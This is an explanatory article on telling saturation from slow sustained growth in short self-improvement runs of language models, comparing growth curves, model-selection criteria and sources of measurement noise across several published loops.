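# Telling saturation from slow sustained growth in short self-improvement runs

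## The question and the competing growth curves

A self-improvement loop is a procedure in which an AI system helps to produce its own next version. The system generates training data, tasks or changes to its own code, some form of checking separates correct output from incorrect, and the result is used to produce the next version. Each pass through this procedure is a round, and the next round starts from the new version. A run is a sequence of rounds from one starting system under one fixed procedure. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out that whether a system has become "better" always depends on an evaluator, which can be anything from a formal proof checker to a human rater. Nearly all the work they surveyed improves a system against a fixed, outside evaluator. They describe such loops as convergent, but only measurements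 can establish whether a particular run is converging, and on what score.

Researchers usually report a run as one score per round. The score tends to rise quickly and then more slowly, and most published runs last only three to six rounds, so they often stop while the score is still rising slowly. The score may be saturating, which means it is approaching a finite level that more rounds of the same procedure would not exceed. Or it may be in slow sustained growth, where the gains keep shrinking but their total has no finite limit.

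### One round of a loop

Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, ran a loop that is simple enough to follow step by step. The system is Qwen3-4B, a small language model. In each round:

1. The model writes short programs in the programming language Lua, on topics from the language's manual.
2. The Lua interpreter, the software that executes such programs, runs each one and records what it prints.
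3. The model predicts the output of each program four times, without running it.
4. Every program that the model got wrong at least once goes into a pool, together with the correct output.
5. Schröder trains the original model afresh on the whole pool, and the newly trained model writes the programs for the next round.

The run used no human answers and no stronger model. The first round added 300 programs to the pool, the second 600 and the third 1,200. On an exam of 2,340 programs that Schröder drew up afterwards, the original model answered 8.3% correctly, and the models from the three rounds answered 8.7%, 13.8% and 16.7%.

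Other loops follow the same outline with different parts. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both proposes coding tasks and solves them, while Python validates the tasks and checks the answers. The reward for proposing a task is one minus the share of the model's own attempts that succeed, so a task it solves one time in four earns 0.75. Tasks it always or never solves earn nothing. As the model improves, this rule pushes it towards harder tasks.

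In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) split the work between three copies of a theorem-proving model. The Conjecturer writes easier problems related to theorems that are still unproved, the Solver tries to prove both, and the Guide scores the Conjecturer's problems for relevance and clarity. A program checks the proofs. They say that nothing in principle limits what such a loop can learn, but that existing versions plateau in practice.

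### Three readings of a flattening series

A series that rises and then flattens may be growing without limit, growing towards a ceiling, or varying by chance around a level that the system has already reached. Slow sustained growth is a reason to run the loop for longer, while saturation is a reason to change it. *SWE-growth* (2026), which trains software-engineering agents, stops a run when performance on a separate development set levels off. Bailey and colleagues responded to plateaus by adding the Guide.

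Chance variation can look like either kind of growth. Suppose a system's true success rate stays at 54% and its developers test it on 250 new questions after each round. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to luck in the draw of questions, is about 3.2 percentage points (the square root of 0.54 × 0.46 / 250). Scores of 51%, 54% and 56% in three successive rounds would all lie within one standard error of 54%, even though they look like steady progress.

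Training also adds random variation. To measure it, researchers must rerun the whole loop from the start with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the computer's random choices). Schröder ran four such repeats. After three rounds, the resulting models answered between 192 and 241 items on an 889-item exam made up of programs that the original model had failed. The standard deviation between repeats was 20.4 items, or 2.3 percentage points, compared with an average third-round gain of 5.7 points on the same exam.

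On the newer exam of 2,340 programs, Schröder estimates that scores rose by between 2.6 and 7.9 points in the second round and between 1.1 and 5.0 in the third. These ranges account for both the choice of programs and the differences between repeats. Both ranges lie above zero, so the late growth is unlikely to have been only noise. But they overlap a good deal, so it is not certain that growth slowed in the third round.

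### Four growth curves

To predict scores for rounds they haven't run, researchers fit a formula to the scores they have. Four formulas cover most of the discussion. In each, y or R is the score, t is the number of rounds completed, and C is the compute used so far, measured in GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for an hour), generated tokens or attempts.

The logarithmic curve has no ceiling:

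y = a + b ln(1 + t)

Here a is the starting score, ln is the natural logarithm and b controls how fast the score grows. Every doubling of 1 + t adds about 0.69 × b to the score. Replacing rounds with compute gives the log-linear law, under which the score rises by a constant amount each time compute grows by a constant factor.

The bounded exponential does have a ceiling:

y = A − D·exp(−kt)

A is the asymptote, the score the curve approaches but never passes. D is the distance from the starting score to the asymptote, and k is the rate of approach. Each round closes the same fraction of the remaining distance. In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) derived a curve of this shape for models that train on their own best answers, with t counted in epochs, or passes through the training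 data.

A power law with a ceiling approaches its asymptote more slowly:

y = A − D/C^B

A is again the asymptote. D is the shortfall from A when C equals 1, and the exponent B sets how quickly that shortfall shrinks. Multiplying the compute by ten divides the shortfall by 10^B.

The log-sigmoid law is S-shaped when the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of compute:

R = R0 + (A − R0)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

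R0 is the starting score and A the asymptote. C_mid is the compute at which the system has made half of its total gain, and B sets the steepness of the climb. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used this curve for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for correct answers, and measured C in GPU-hours. Bailey and colleagues applied it to their self-play loop and measured C in answers generated. Khatri and colleagues show that the formula reduces to the power law with a ceiling once C is far above C_mid, so the two differ mainly early in a run. In their terms, a change to the training method can raise the ceiling A, or it can alter B and C_mid so that the system approaches the same ceiling with less compute.

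Both groups fit a curve by choosing the values of these constants that minimize the sum of the squared residuals, which are the vertical gaps between the measured scores and the curve. Small residuals are weak evidence for a curve when there are few scores. A three-round run yields four scores, counting the starting one, and the bounded exponential already has three adjustable constants.

The table below uses invented constants to show how little we can learn from a good fit. Each round uses one unit of compute.

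| Curve | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 10 | Round 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (a = 40, b = 10) | 40.0 | 46.9 | 51.0 | 53.9 | 56.1 | 64.0 | 86.2 | none |
| Bounded exponential (A = 60, D = 20, k = 0.4) | 40.0 | 46.6 | 51.0 | 54.0 | 56.0 | 59.6 | 60.0 | 60 |
| Power law with a ceiling (A = 100, D = 60, B = 0.19, C = t + 1) | 40.0 | 47.4 | 51.3 | 53.9 | 55.8 | 62.0 | 75.0 | 100 |
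| Log-sigmoid (R0 = 40, A = 68, C_mid = 3, B = 1, C = t) | 40.0 | 47.0 | 51.2 | 54.0 | 56.0 | 61.5 | 67.2 | 68 |

Over the first four rounds, the curves stay within about 0.8 points of each other, a quarter of the standard error on the 250-question exam described above. By round 100, they range from 60 to 86. The logarithmic curve would pass 100 after roughly 400 rounds, which is impossible for a percentage score. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) notes that gains on a capped score must eventually shrink, whatever the system does.

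### Shrinking gains with and without a limit

A self-improvement loop may well have a ceiling, but the fact that each round adds less than the one before does not establish it. *Better, Faster* (2026) extended a loop from three rounds to five and tracked a small model's accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The gains became smaller, which the paper takes as "indicating the existence of an upper-bound for self-improvement training".

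One hypothetical system gains 1 point in its first round, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Another gains 1, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. After three rounds their totals are 1.83 and 1.75, and both curves are visibly flattening.

The second system can never gain more than 2 points in total, because each round covers half of the remaining distance to 2. The first system has no such limit, because its gains can be split into an endless series of groups that each add more than half a point. The terms 1/3 and 1/4 form one such group. The next four terms, from 1/5 to 1/8, form another, since none of them is smaller than 1/8, and the eight after that form a third. Each group takes twice as many rounds as the last, so the total grows extremely slowly, reaching about 5.2 after 100 rounds and about 14.4 after a million.

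The running total of the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., closely follows a logarithmic curve. The halving gains form a geometric series, which corresponds to the bounded exponential. The power law with a ceiling falls between the two. Its gains add up to a finite limit for any B above zero, but when B is small the limit is so far away that the curve is hard to tell from logarithmic growth. In the table, the power law is still 25 points below its ceiling after 100 rounds.

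These cases differ in how fast the gains shrink. For the logarithmic curve in the table, the ratio of each gain to the previous one rises from 0.58 to 0.71 to 0.78 and keeps climbing towards 1. For the bounded exponential, it stays at 0.67. Telling the two curves apart therefore requires estimating ratios of small differences between noisy scores, which is much harder than estimating the scores themselves.

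There is little reason to expect one formula to fit every loop. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) examined three systems that repeatedly update themselves: a language model revising its own drafts, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm and a statistical search method. The size of the changes between drafts fell exponentially to a floor, the reinforcement-learning updates decayed geometrically, and the search method's tendency to explore declined as a power law. The paper counts all three as saturation. The geometric case implies a limit because geometrically shrinking steps have a finite sum. A power-law decline is less conclusive, since steps that shrink as 1/t also follow a power law but add up without limit.

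### Rounds and compute as horizontal axes

A chart of score against rounds gives every round the same width, although rounds seldom take the same amount of training. Schröder's three rounds took 75, 225 and 525 training steps, because each one retrained the model on a larger pool. The choice of axis changes how sharply that run appears to flatten. The third gain was 58% of the second when measured per round (2.9 points against 5.0), 75% per doubling of the pool, and only 29% per program added to the pool, because the third round added twice as many programs as the second.

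In *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025), a model repeatedly revised its own answers. Their quality levelled off after about three passes, while total processing time grew exponentially with the number of passes. A plot of quality against processing time would therefore be mostly flat.

Changing the horizontal axis from rounds to total compute can turn one formula into another. Suppose each round uses twice as much compute as the last. A score that rises by 5 points every round is a straight line against rounds, but against total compute it soon gains about 5 points per doubling, which is the log-linear law. Similarly, a bounded exponential in rounds becomes very nearly a power law in compute, with the same ceiling. The ceiling stays the same because changing the horizontal axis doesn't change the scores. But a claim that a run follows an exponential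 or a power law means little unless it specifies the axis.

Many charts of AI performance use a logarithmic compute axis, on which each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) warns that logarithmic growth looks like a straight line on such a chart, so progress can look steady even as the compute it requires rises steeply. Benchmark curves often look straight for scores between about 20% and 80%, and the S-shape appears only over a wider range of compute. A straight segment could therefore fit either the log-linear law, which has no ceiling, or the middle of a log-sigmoid curve, which has one.

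## Published runs of three to six rounds

Four recent studies, on mathematics, general knowledge, tool use and open-ended research tasks, ran self-improvement loops for three rounds. One of them also ran two earlier algorithms, SPIN and SPACE, for three rounds as a comparison. Three of the studies then extended some runs to five or six rounds to see whether the improvement would continue. Most of the scores flattened. Two studies concluded that the improvement had reached a limit, while the other two concluded that it could continue, in one case only for the larger model tested.

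### Flattening read as a limit

*EvoCoT* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on maths problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets that a model had failed in all eight attempts. In each round, the model sees a problem with its correct answer and writes out reasoning that leads to that answer. The reasoning stays in the training set only if the model can reach the correct answer by following it. The model then practises solving the problem with the reasoning provided, and training removes one step of the reasoning at a time until the model has to work from the question alone.

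The three models had already been through ordinary reinforcement learning. Their average scores on six maths tests were:

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 63.6 | 64.3 | 66.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2 | 52.2 | 53.5 | 52.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 19.5 | 20.2 | 20.4 | 19.3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the loop saturates after one or two rounds, but all three scores fell in the third round, whereas a saturating score keeps rising by smaller and smaller amounts. The fall suggests either chance variation or harmful training. These are hard to tell apart here because the table gives only one series per model, without error bars.

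The average also gives equal weight to tests of very different sizes. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions and AMC 2023 has 40, so one more correct answer on AIME raises the six-test average by 0.56 points. The third-round fall for Qwen2.5-7B was about that large. On the four larger tests, its average goes from 61.2 to 60.6, 60.2 and then 61.4, which makes round 2 the worst round instead of the best. The fall for R1-Qwen-1.5B comes almost entirely from Minerva Math, where its score dropped from 42.8 to 36.8. The fall is clearer for Llama3.1-8B, which dropped from 80.5 to 73.3 on GSM8K, a test with more than 1,000 questions, and from 23.8 to 20.4 on MATH.

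The better evidence for a limit comes from the problems that the models never learned to solve. For some of them, the model could not produce valid reasoning even when given the answer, and either rejected the answer or attached it to an unrelated explanation. Liu and colleagues also found that more than 30 of the unsolved problems, about 10%, had wrong answers in the training data. A loop that draws on a fixed set of problems will eventually run out of usable ones, and counting the problems that still yield valid reasoning in each round would show how close it is to doing so. The test scores support a narrower claim, that a third round did not raise the average further for any of the three models and probably damaged the weakest one.

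Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, studied a loop with a fixed target. Their algorithm, SPIF, starts from 50,000 chat prompts with reference answers. In each round, the model answers every prompt, and training makes the reference answers more likely and the model's own earlier answers less likely. From the second round on, the training data combines the two most recent rounds.

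The main experiment ran for three rounds with five random seeds on each of three models. For Qwen3-4B, the average score on four tests of knowledge and common sense was 63.2 at the start and 65.6, 66.3 and 66.7 after rounds 1, 2 and 3. Li and colleagues later ran six rounds with this model and published the scores as a chart, which levels off after round 3. They conclude that self-play "cannot bootstrap infinitely and has an upper limit", in line with their theory of the algorithm.

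This is stronger evidence of a plateau than three falling scores. A logarithmic curve fitted to the first four averages would reach 68.3 by round 6, about 1.7 points above the round-3 score, so flat scores from round 3 to round 6 count against growth at that pace, though they don't rule out much slower growth. The design gives a separate reason to expect a limit, because a model whose answers already match the reference answers has nothing left to imitate.

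In the six-round run, this algorithm, with this dataset and model, stopped making visible gains on these four tests after about three rounds. The experiment does not establish the broader conclusion about self-play, because many self-play loops have no reference answers and keep producing new tasks.

### Flattening read as room for growth

*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trains models to call software tools without human-written examples. One copy of a model, the Generator, writes a user request, a list of available tools and the correct tool call. A second copy, the Solver, has to produce that call from the request and the list. The Generator gets the highest reward for tasks that the Solver gets right between 25% and 75% of the time. In each round, the trained Generator writes 10,000 candidate tasks, and filtering reduces these to 2,000 for the Solver to train on.

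Acikgoz and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models and measured their average scores over five tool-use tests. After three rounds, the average had risen from 15.5% to 30.6% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, from 24.9% to 47.8% for the 1.5-billion model, and from 44.0% to 48.5% for the 3-billion model. When training was extended to five rounds, the smaller models typically peaked around round 3 and then levelled off or declined slightly. The 3-billion model kept improving, with "no signs of saturation". The researchers suggest that larger models converge later.

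This may be right, but a slow approach to a ceiling would also look like steady growth over five rounds. For example, a bounded exponential with a rate of 0.1 per round could start at 44.0 and gain 4.5 points in three rounds, as the larger model did. Its first five gains would be 1.7, 1.5, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.1 points. The series would look almost straight, although its ceiling is about 61. A model that improves slowly needs more rounds before any flattening becomes visible, and the 3-billion-parameter model gained only a fifth as much in three rounds as the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

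Acikgoz and colleagues say that preliminary repeats showed little variation, but they had not yet done a full analysis of the standard errors. Their data support the claim that the larger model was still improving when the smaller ones had stopped. The data don't show whether the larger model has a limit or, if it does, whether that limit is higher than the smaller models'.

The longest of these runs with a published score for every round comes from Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*. Their loop covers open-ended tasks such as research questions, summaries and plans, which have no single correct answer. It gives three roles to copies of one model:

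1. The Challenger reads a Wikipedia document and writes a task based on it.
2. The Judge, a copy of the original model that never changes, writes grading criteria from the same document.
3. The Solver answers the task by searching for information, without having been shown the document.
4. The Judge grades the answer. The Challenger earns the most when the Solver meets about half of the criteria.

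Both the Challenger and the Solver train for 20 steps per round. A separate commercial model graded the answers on eight tests, and the average scores over three rounds were:

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 30.9 | 33.0 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 43.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 35.8 | 37.9 | 38.5 |

Kwan and colleagues then ran Qwen3-8B for three more rounds with the same settings, and it scored 43.9, 44.4 and 44.8. They take these gains as proof that training the Challenger alongside the Solver "enables sustainable self-improvement".

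In a control run, the Challenger stopped training after round 1. The Solver's score then rose only from 39.7 to 40.5 by round 3, compared with 43.1 in the full loop, because the tasks became too easy for it. This is good evidence that adapting the tasks helped during those rounds. But the control stopped at round 3, so it can't show what produced the gains in rounds 4 to 6 or how long the benefit would last.

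Two other variants changed direction suddenly. One left out the quality checks on the Challenger's tasks, and the other left out the penalty for long answers. Both stayed close to the full loop through round 2, then fell in round 3 to 37.4 and 32.8, below the original model's 37.7. After two rounds, all three curves looked similar and promising. No growth formula fitted to those rounds could have predicted the collapse, because all of the formulas assume that the same process continues.

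### Similar curves, opposite conclusions

| Loop | Study | Longest run | Course of the score | Authors' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCoT | Liu and colleagues | 3 rounds | Rises for two rounds, then falls | Saturates after one or two rounds |
| SPIF | Li and colleagues | 6 rounds | Rises, then levels off after round 3 | Self-play has an upper limit |
| Tool-R0 | Acikgoz and colleagues | 5 rounds | Smaller models level off or decline, the largest Qwen model keeps rising | Larger models saturate later |
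| SCOPE | Kwan and colleagues | 6 rounds | Rises every round, with shrinking late gains | Improvement is sustainable |

After round 3, the extended SCOPE run gained another 1.7 points, while the extended SPIF run gained little or nothing. A reader could not have predicted this difference from the first three rounds. With SPIF, Qwen3-4B gained 2.4, 0.7 and 0.4 points, so the third round supplied 11% of the three-round total. With SCOPE, OLMo-3-7B gained 5.1, 2.1 and 0.6 points, and the third round supplied 8%. By this measure, the SCOPE run had flattened slightly more by round 3 than the SPIF run, which became evidence for an upper limit.

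Kwan and colleagues extended the Qwen3-8B run rather than the OLMo run because Qwen3-8B was the strongest of their three models. Its score had also flattened the least, with 22% of its gain coming in the third round. A six-round OLMo run might have given a different impression of the same loop.

The conclusions also match what each design would lead a researcher to expect. EvoCoT has a fixed set of problems and SPIF has a fixed set of answers to imitate, so a limit naturally explains why the scores stop rising. Tool-R0 and SCOPE generate harder tasks as the Solver improves, which makes further growth seem more plausible. This argument about mechanisms is reasonable, but it should count as evidence separate from the scores. A task generator can keep adapting while the Solver's test scores approach a ceiling, as may have happened with the smaller models in Tool-R0.

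### Two curves for the six-round SCOPE run

The extended SCOPE run gives seven scores, counting the start, which is enough to compare a logarithmic curve with a bounded exponential. Fitting the logarithmic curve is an ordinary linear regression of the score on ln(1 + t). For the bounded exponential, one tries many values of the rate k, runs a regression on exp(−kt) for each, and keeps the value that gives the smallest sum of squared residuals. The best fits are:

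Logarithmic: y = 37.54 + 3.84 ln(1 + t)

Bounded exponential: y = 45.88 − 8.30 exp(−0.351t)

The root-mean-square error is 0.25 points for the logarithmic curve and 0.16 for the bounded one (this error is the square root of the average squared residual).

| Round | Measured score | Logarithmic curve | Bounded exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.7 | 37.5 | 37.6 |
| 1 | 39.7 | 40.2 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 41.9 | 41.8 | 41.8 |
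| 3 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 43.0 |
| 4 | 43.9 | 43.7 | 43.8 |
| 5 | 44.4 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| 6 | 44.8 | 45.0 | 44.9 |
| 10 | – | 46.7 | 45.6 |
| 20 | – | 49.2 | 45.9 |

The curves differ by at most 0.17 points in the rounds that Kwan and colleagues measured, but by 1.1 points at round 10 and 3.4 at round 20. Under the bounded curve, the model had made almost 90% of its possible gain by round 6, while under the logarithmic curve it would gain another 4.4 points by round 20 and keep improving after that.

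The bounded exponential fits better, but the difference is smaller than the plausible error in the scores. Each score is an average over eight tests, and scores on the individual tests moved up and down by several tenths of a point. On WildBench, for example, the model scored 46.9, 46.1 and 46.9 in rounds 2, 3 and 4. If each of the eight tests had an independent error of half a point, the average would have an error of about 0.18 points, slightly more than the largest gap between the two curves.

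More than half of the bounded curve's advantage comes from round 1, where the measured score was 39.7, compared with 40.0 on the bounded curve and 40.2 on the logarithmic curve. Such an early score is weak evidence of whether growth will stop later. Round 1 is also unusual because the model learned the format for searching in several steps during that round. For this reason, Kwan and colleagues avoided using the original model as the baseline in one of their analyses.

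One could therefore leave out the starting score and count from round 1. The error of a logarithmic curve in ln(t) then falls to 0.11 points, less than half of what it was before, and the error of the bounded exponential falls to 0.05 points. The bounded exponential still fits better, but this defensible change in the starting point lowers its estimated ceiling from 45.9 to 45.3, a drop larger than the model's gain in the last round.

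Other ceilings fit the full series almost as well. A bounded exponential with a ceiling of 47.4 and a rate of 0.24 has an error of 0.27 points, close to that of the logarithmic curve. Its forecast for round 10 is 46.5, 0.2 below the logarithmic forecast. A power law with a ceiling, fitted with the exponent set to 0.1 and compute counted as t + 1, has an error of 0.26 points and a ceiling of about 80. So even if the run has a ceiling, we can't tell from these scores whether it is just above the last measurement or far above it.

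The rate at which the gains shrink is no more decisive. The average of the eight test scores rose by 0.55 points in the fifth round and 0.40 in the sixth, so the sixth-round gain was 73% of the fifth. The bounded exponential predicts 70% and the logarithmic curve 85%. If the final average had been 0.1 points higher, the ratio would have been 91%.

### R² and AICc with seven scores

Researchers often report R², the share of the variation in the scores that a curve accounts for, to show that the curve fits well. R² is one minus the ratio of the sum of squared residuals to the sum of squared distances between the scores and their mean.

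For the SCOPE run, R² is 0.990 for the logarithmic curve and 0.996 for the bounded exponential. Both values are high largely because the scores rose by seven points with no reversals, and almost any smoothly rising curve accounts for most of such a rise. Even a straight line, which adds the same 1.2 points every round and clearly has the wrong shape, reaches 0.91. R² mainly reflects the large early gains, so it is a poor way to judge whether there is a ceiling, which depends on the small late gains.

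R² also makes no allowance for the number of adjustable constants. The logarithmic curve has two and the bounded exponential has three, so the bounded one has more freedom to follow chance variation. Information criteria add a penalty for this freedom. The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, is

AIC = n ln(S/n) + 2K

where n is the number of scores and S is the sum of squared residuals. K is the number of quantities estimated from the data, which includes the size of the random error as well as the constants of the curve. A lower value is better.

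AIC is too lenient towards flexible curves when there are few data points. AICc, the version for small samples, adds a correction:

AICc = AIC + 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1)

With hundreds of scores the correction is negligible. With seven, it determines the result:

| Quantity | Logarithmic curve | Bounded exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated quantities (K) | 3 | 4 |
| Sum of squared residuals (S) | 0.431 | 0.169 |
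| R² | 0.990 | 0.996 |
| AIC | −13.5 | −18.1 |
| Small-sample correction | 8 | 20 |
| AICc | −5.5 | 1.9 |

AIC favours the bounded exponential by 4.5, but AICc favours the logarithmic curve by 7.5. Analysts would normally treat gaps of this size as meaningful, so a researcher could report either curve as the better fit by choosing the criterion. The AICc gap also depends on K, the number of estimated quantities. If K leaves out the size of the random error, AICc favours the logarithmic curve by only 0.5, which is practically a tie.

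AICc is the more suitable of the two for a small sample, but the logarithmic curve's lower AICc here is not evidence of unlimited growth. The bounded exponential has one extra constant, which raises its AICc by 14 points, 2 from the ordinary penalty and 12 from the correction. To offset that, its sum of squared residuals would have to be less than a seventh of the logarithmic curve's. A rough calculation shows that even if the bounded exponential in the table were exactly true, the logarithmic curve would still tend to have the lower AICc unless the random error in each score was below about 0.06 points. Rounding the scores to one decimal place already introduces an error of about 0.03.

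AICc can't be used for this comparison in runs of fewer than five rounds. Four rounds give five scores, so n − K − 1 is zero for the bounded exponential and the correction divides by zero. With three rounds the denominator is negative, so the correction lowers AICc instead of raising it, which is meaningless for a penalty. With five rounds the correction can be computed, but it is 40 for the bounded exponential.

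Both criteria, as given here, also assume that errors in different rounds are independent. In most self-improvement loops they are not, because each round starts from the previous model. A lucky training step in round 2 can raise every later score, and the resulting bend may look like a change in the rate of growth. Seven scores from one run therefore contain less information about the loop than seven independent measurements would. Repeating the whole run would show how much of the curve's shape recurs.

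Even so, the late gains in the SCOPE run were probably not only noise. Between rounds 3 and 6, 22 of the 24 changes in individual test scores (eight tests over three rounds) were increases. These changes are not fully independent, since the same model took all eight tests, but such a consistent pattern is hard to explain if the model had stopped improving at round 3. Kwan and colleagues can reasonably claim that Qwen3-8B was still improving in round 6, by less than half a point per round. "Sustainable" is a fair description if it means that gains lasted for six rounds, but the scores fit growth without limit about as well as they fit a ceiling one point above the last measurement.

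## Plateaus and gains that come from the measurement

The two curves fitted to the extended SCOPE run differ by less than the plausible error in its scores. Measurement error can also make a reported score climb for dozens of rounds while the system stays the same, or level off while the system is still improving.

### Luck in the choice of questions

A test is a sample of the questions that its developers could have asked. If a system would answer a share p of all those questions correctly, and the test contains n of them, the standard error of its score is

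SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

| Test questions | Standard error at 50% correct | Standard error at 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 points | 5.5 points |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.9 points |

A score's error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. Late gains in runs of three to six rounds are often below one point per round, which is less than the error of a single score near 50%, even on 1,000 questions.

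Testing two rounds on the same questions reduces the error in the measured gain, because a question that is hard for one version is usually hard for the next, so part of the luck cancels out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, when each model answers every question once, the error in the difference between two models is about as large as the error in one model's score. On 500 questions that is about 2.2 points; it would be about 3.2 if the models answered different sets of questions. Successive versions of one system tend to be more alike than two unrelated models, so the error in a round-to-round gain can be even smaller.

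### Random answers, judges and repeated runs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. This sampling error is separate from luck in the choice of questions. Wang splits the variance of a score accordingly:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between answers to the same question

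The standard error formula covers both sampling error and test-item error when the model answers each question once, but the distinction matters when it answers each question several times. A model with a 50% chance of solving every question has only sampling error, and averaging 16 answers per question cuts that error to a quarter. A model that always solves half of the questions and never solves the others has only test-item error, which extra answers will not reduce.

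Sampling error alone can be larger than the gains researchers report. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) scored nine models with 20 random seeds each. On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, some models' scores varied by up to 15 points. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between single runs. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words.

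Averaging makes scores more stable, but it can make a small test look more precise than it is. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, a 2026 study of models that learn without an answer key, averaged scores over 32 answers per question. Rescoring fixed models on AIME 2024 with new seeds gave a standard deviation of only 0.7 to 1.2 points. Every rescoring used the same 30 questions, so this figure excludes the variation that would come from drawing different questions.

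A chart of scores over a training run also hides error from the choice of test items, as Wang points out, because every point comes from the same test. In one pair of training runs that started from the same model, this error in the difference between the runs was only about a sixth of the sampling error. A smooth series is therefore reasonable evidence that a system improved on questions like those in the test, but weaker evidence of its exact level.

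Open-ended tasks add judge error because a person or another model has to grade the answers. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one configuration five times and got an average score of 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.94. About 60% of the variance came from whether the agent reached a state that passed formal checks, and most of the rest came from two other components of the score, so judge error was probably small.

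Consistent grading can still be wrong. A judge that favours long answers will favour them every time, so grading the same answers again won't expose the bias. Judges may also be unable to tell which version is better. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) had language models read records of a coding agent's work and compare the written instructions it had followed. Their three judging methods picked the better instructions 45% to 49% of the time, no better than tossing a coin.

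None of these errors includes the variation between repeats, which would remain even on a perfect test. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a model with the same data and settings, changing only the seed. The variation between the trained models was roughly twice the ±3.4 points attributed to the choice of 1,000 test questions. Schröder's repeats had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, also more than the formula's standard error of about 1.4.

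Repeats don't always vary this much. Three training runs in the self-distillation study differed by only 0.3 points. The variation therefore has to be measured, and Zeng and colleagues have done this on by far the largest scale. They did 1,030 runs across seven methods that improve an agent by rewriting its instructions, memory or supporting code. After they removed scoring error, the standard deviation between repeats ranged from 0 to 12.3 points, depending on the method, model and benchmark.

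In the 16 runs they followed round by round, the repeats' scores also diverged over time. All repeats started from the same instructions, so the standard deviation between them began at zero, and it reached about 2 to 5 points by the last round. This is a problem for curve fitting because the later scores, which carry most of the information about a ceiling, also vary most between repeats.

Repeating a whole run takes a lot of compute. For ordinary training, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes a way to estimate noise with less compute, based on how much the score varies among the last few saved versions of one model. That estimate doesn't include how much the score would differ if the loop had taken a different path in round 2, so it is a poor substitute for repeated runs here.

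Detecting a small gain takes many repeat runs, because halving the gain roughly quadruples the number needed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that it takes about 9 runs to detect a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified and about 36 to detect a 1-point gain. Whether adding questions or adding repeats helps more depends on which source of error is larger.

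### The best-so-far artefact

Many loops produce dozens of versions and report the highest score reached so far. That number cannot fall, and it tends to rise even when no version is better than any other.

Suppose a loop produces 80 versions, each with a true success rate of 50%, and tests each one on 200 questions. The standard error of each score is 3.5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of 80 scores will be on average about 2.43 standard errors above the true value, or 8.6 points too high. The expected best-so-far score rises as follows:

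| Versions tested | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best score | 50.0 | 54.1 | 55.4 | 56.6 | 57.6 | 58.6 | 59.4 |

Each doubling adds about one point, so the series is nearly a straight line on a logarithmic axis. When the number of versions, K, is large, the excess grows roughly in proportion to √(ln K). An analyst could easily mistake this for slow sustained growth, although the system has not changed.

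In real loops, the versions differ in quality and make many of the same mistakes. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, allow for both. In their model, the expected excess for the best of K candidates on fresh questions is

excess = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, excluding any error they all share. h² is the share of the variance σ² due to real differences in quality, and κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws (1.03 for 4 candidates and 2.43 for 80). If the candidates are equally good, h² is zero and the winner's whole advantage is luck. Overlap between the candidates' answers makes σ smaller. In the example above, any two versions disagree on half of the questions. If they disagreed on only a fifth, the excess would fall from 8.6 to 5.4 points.

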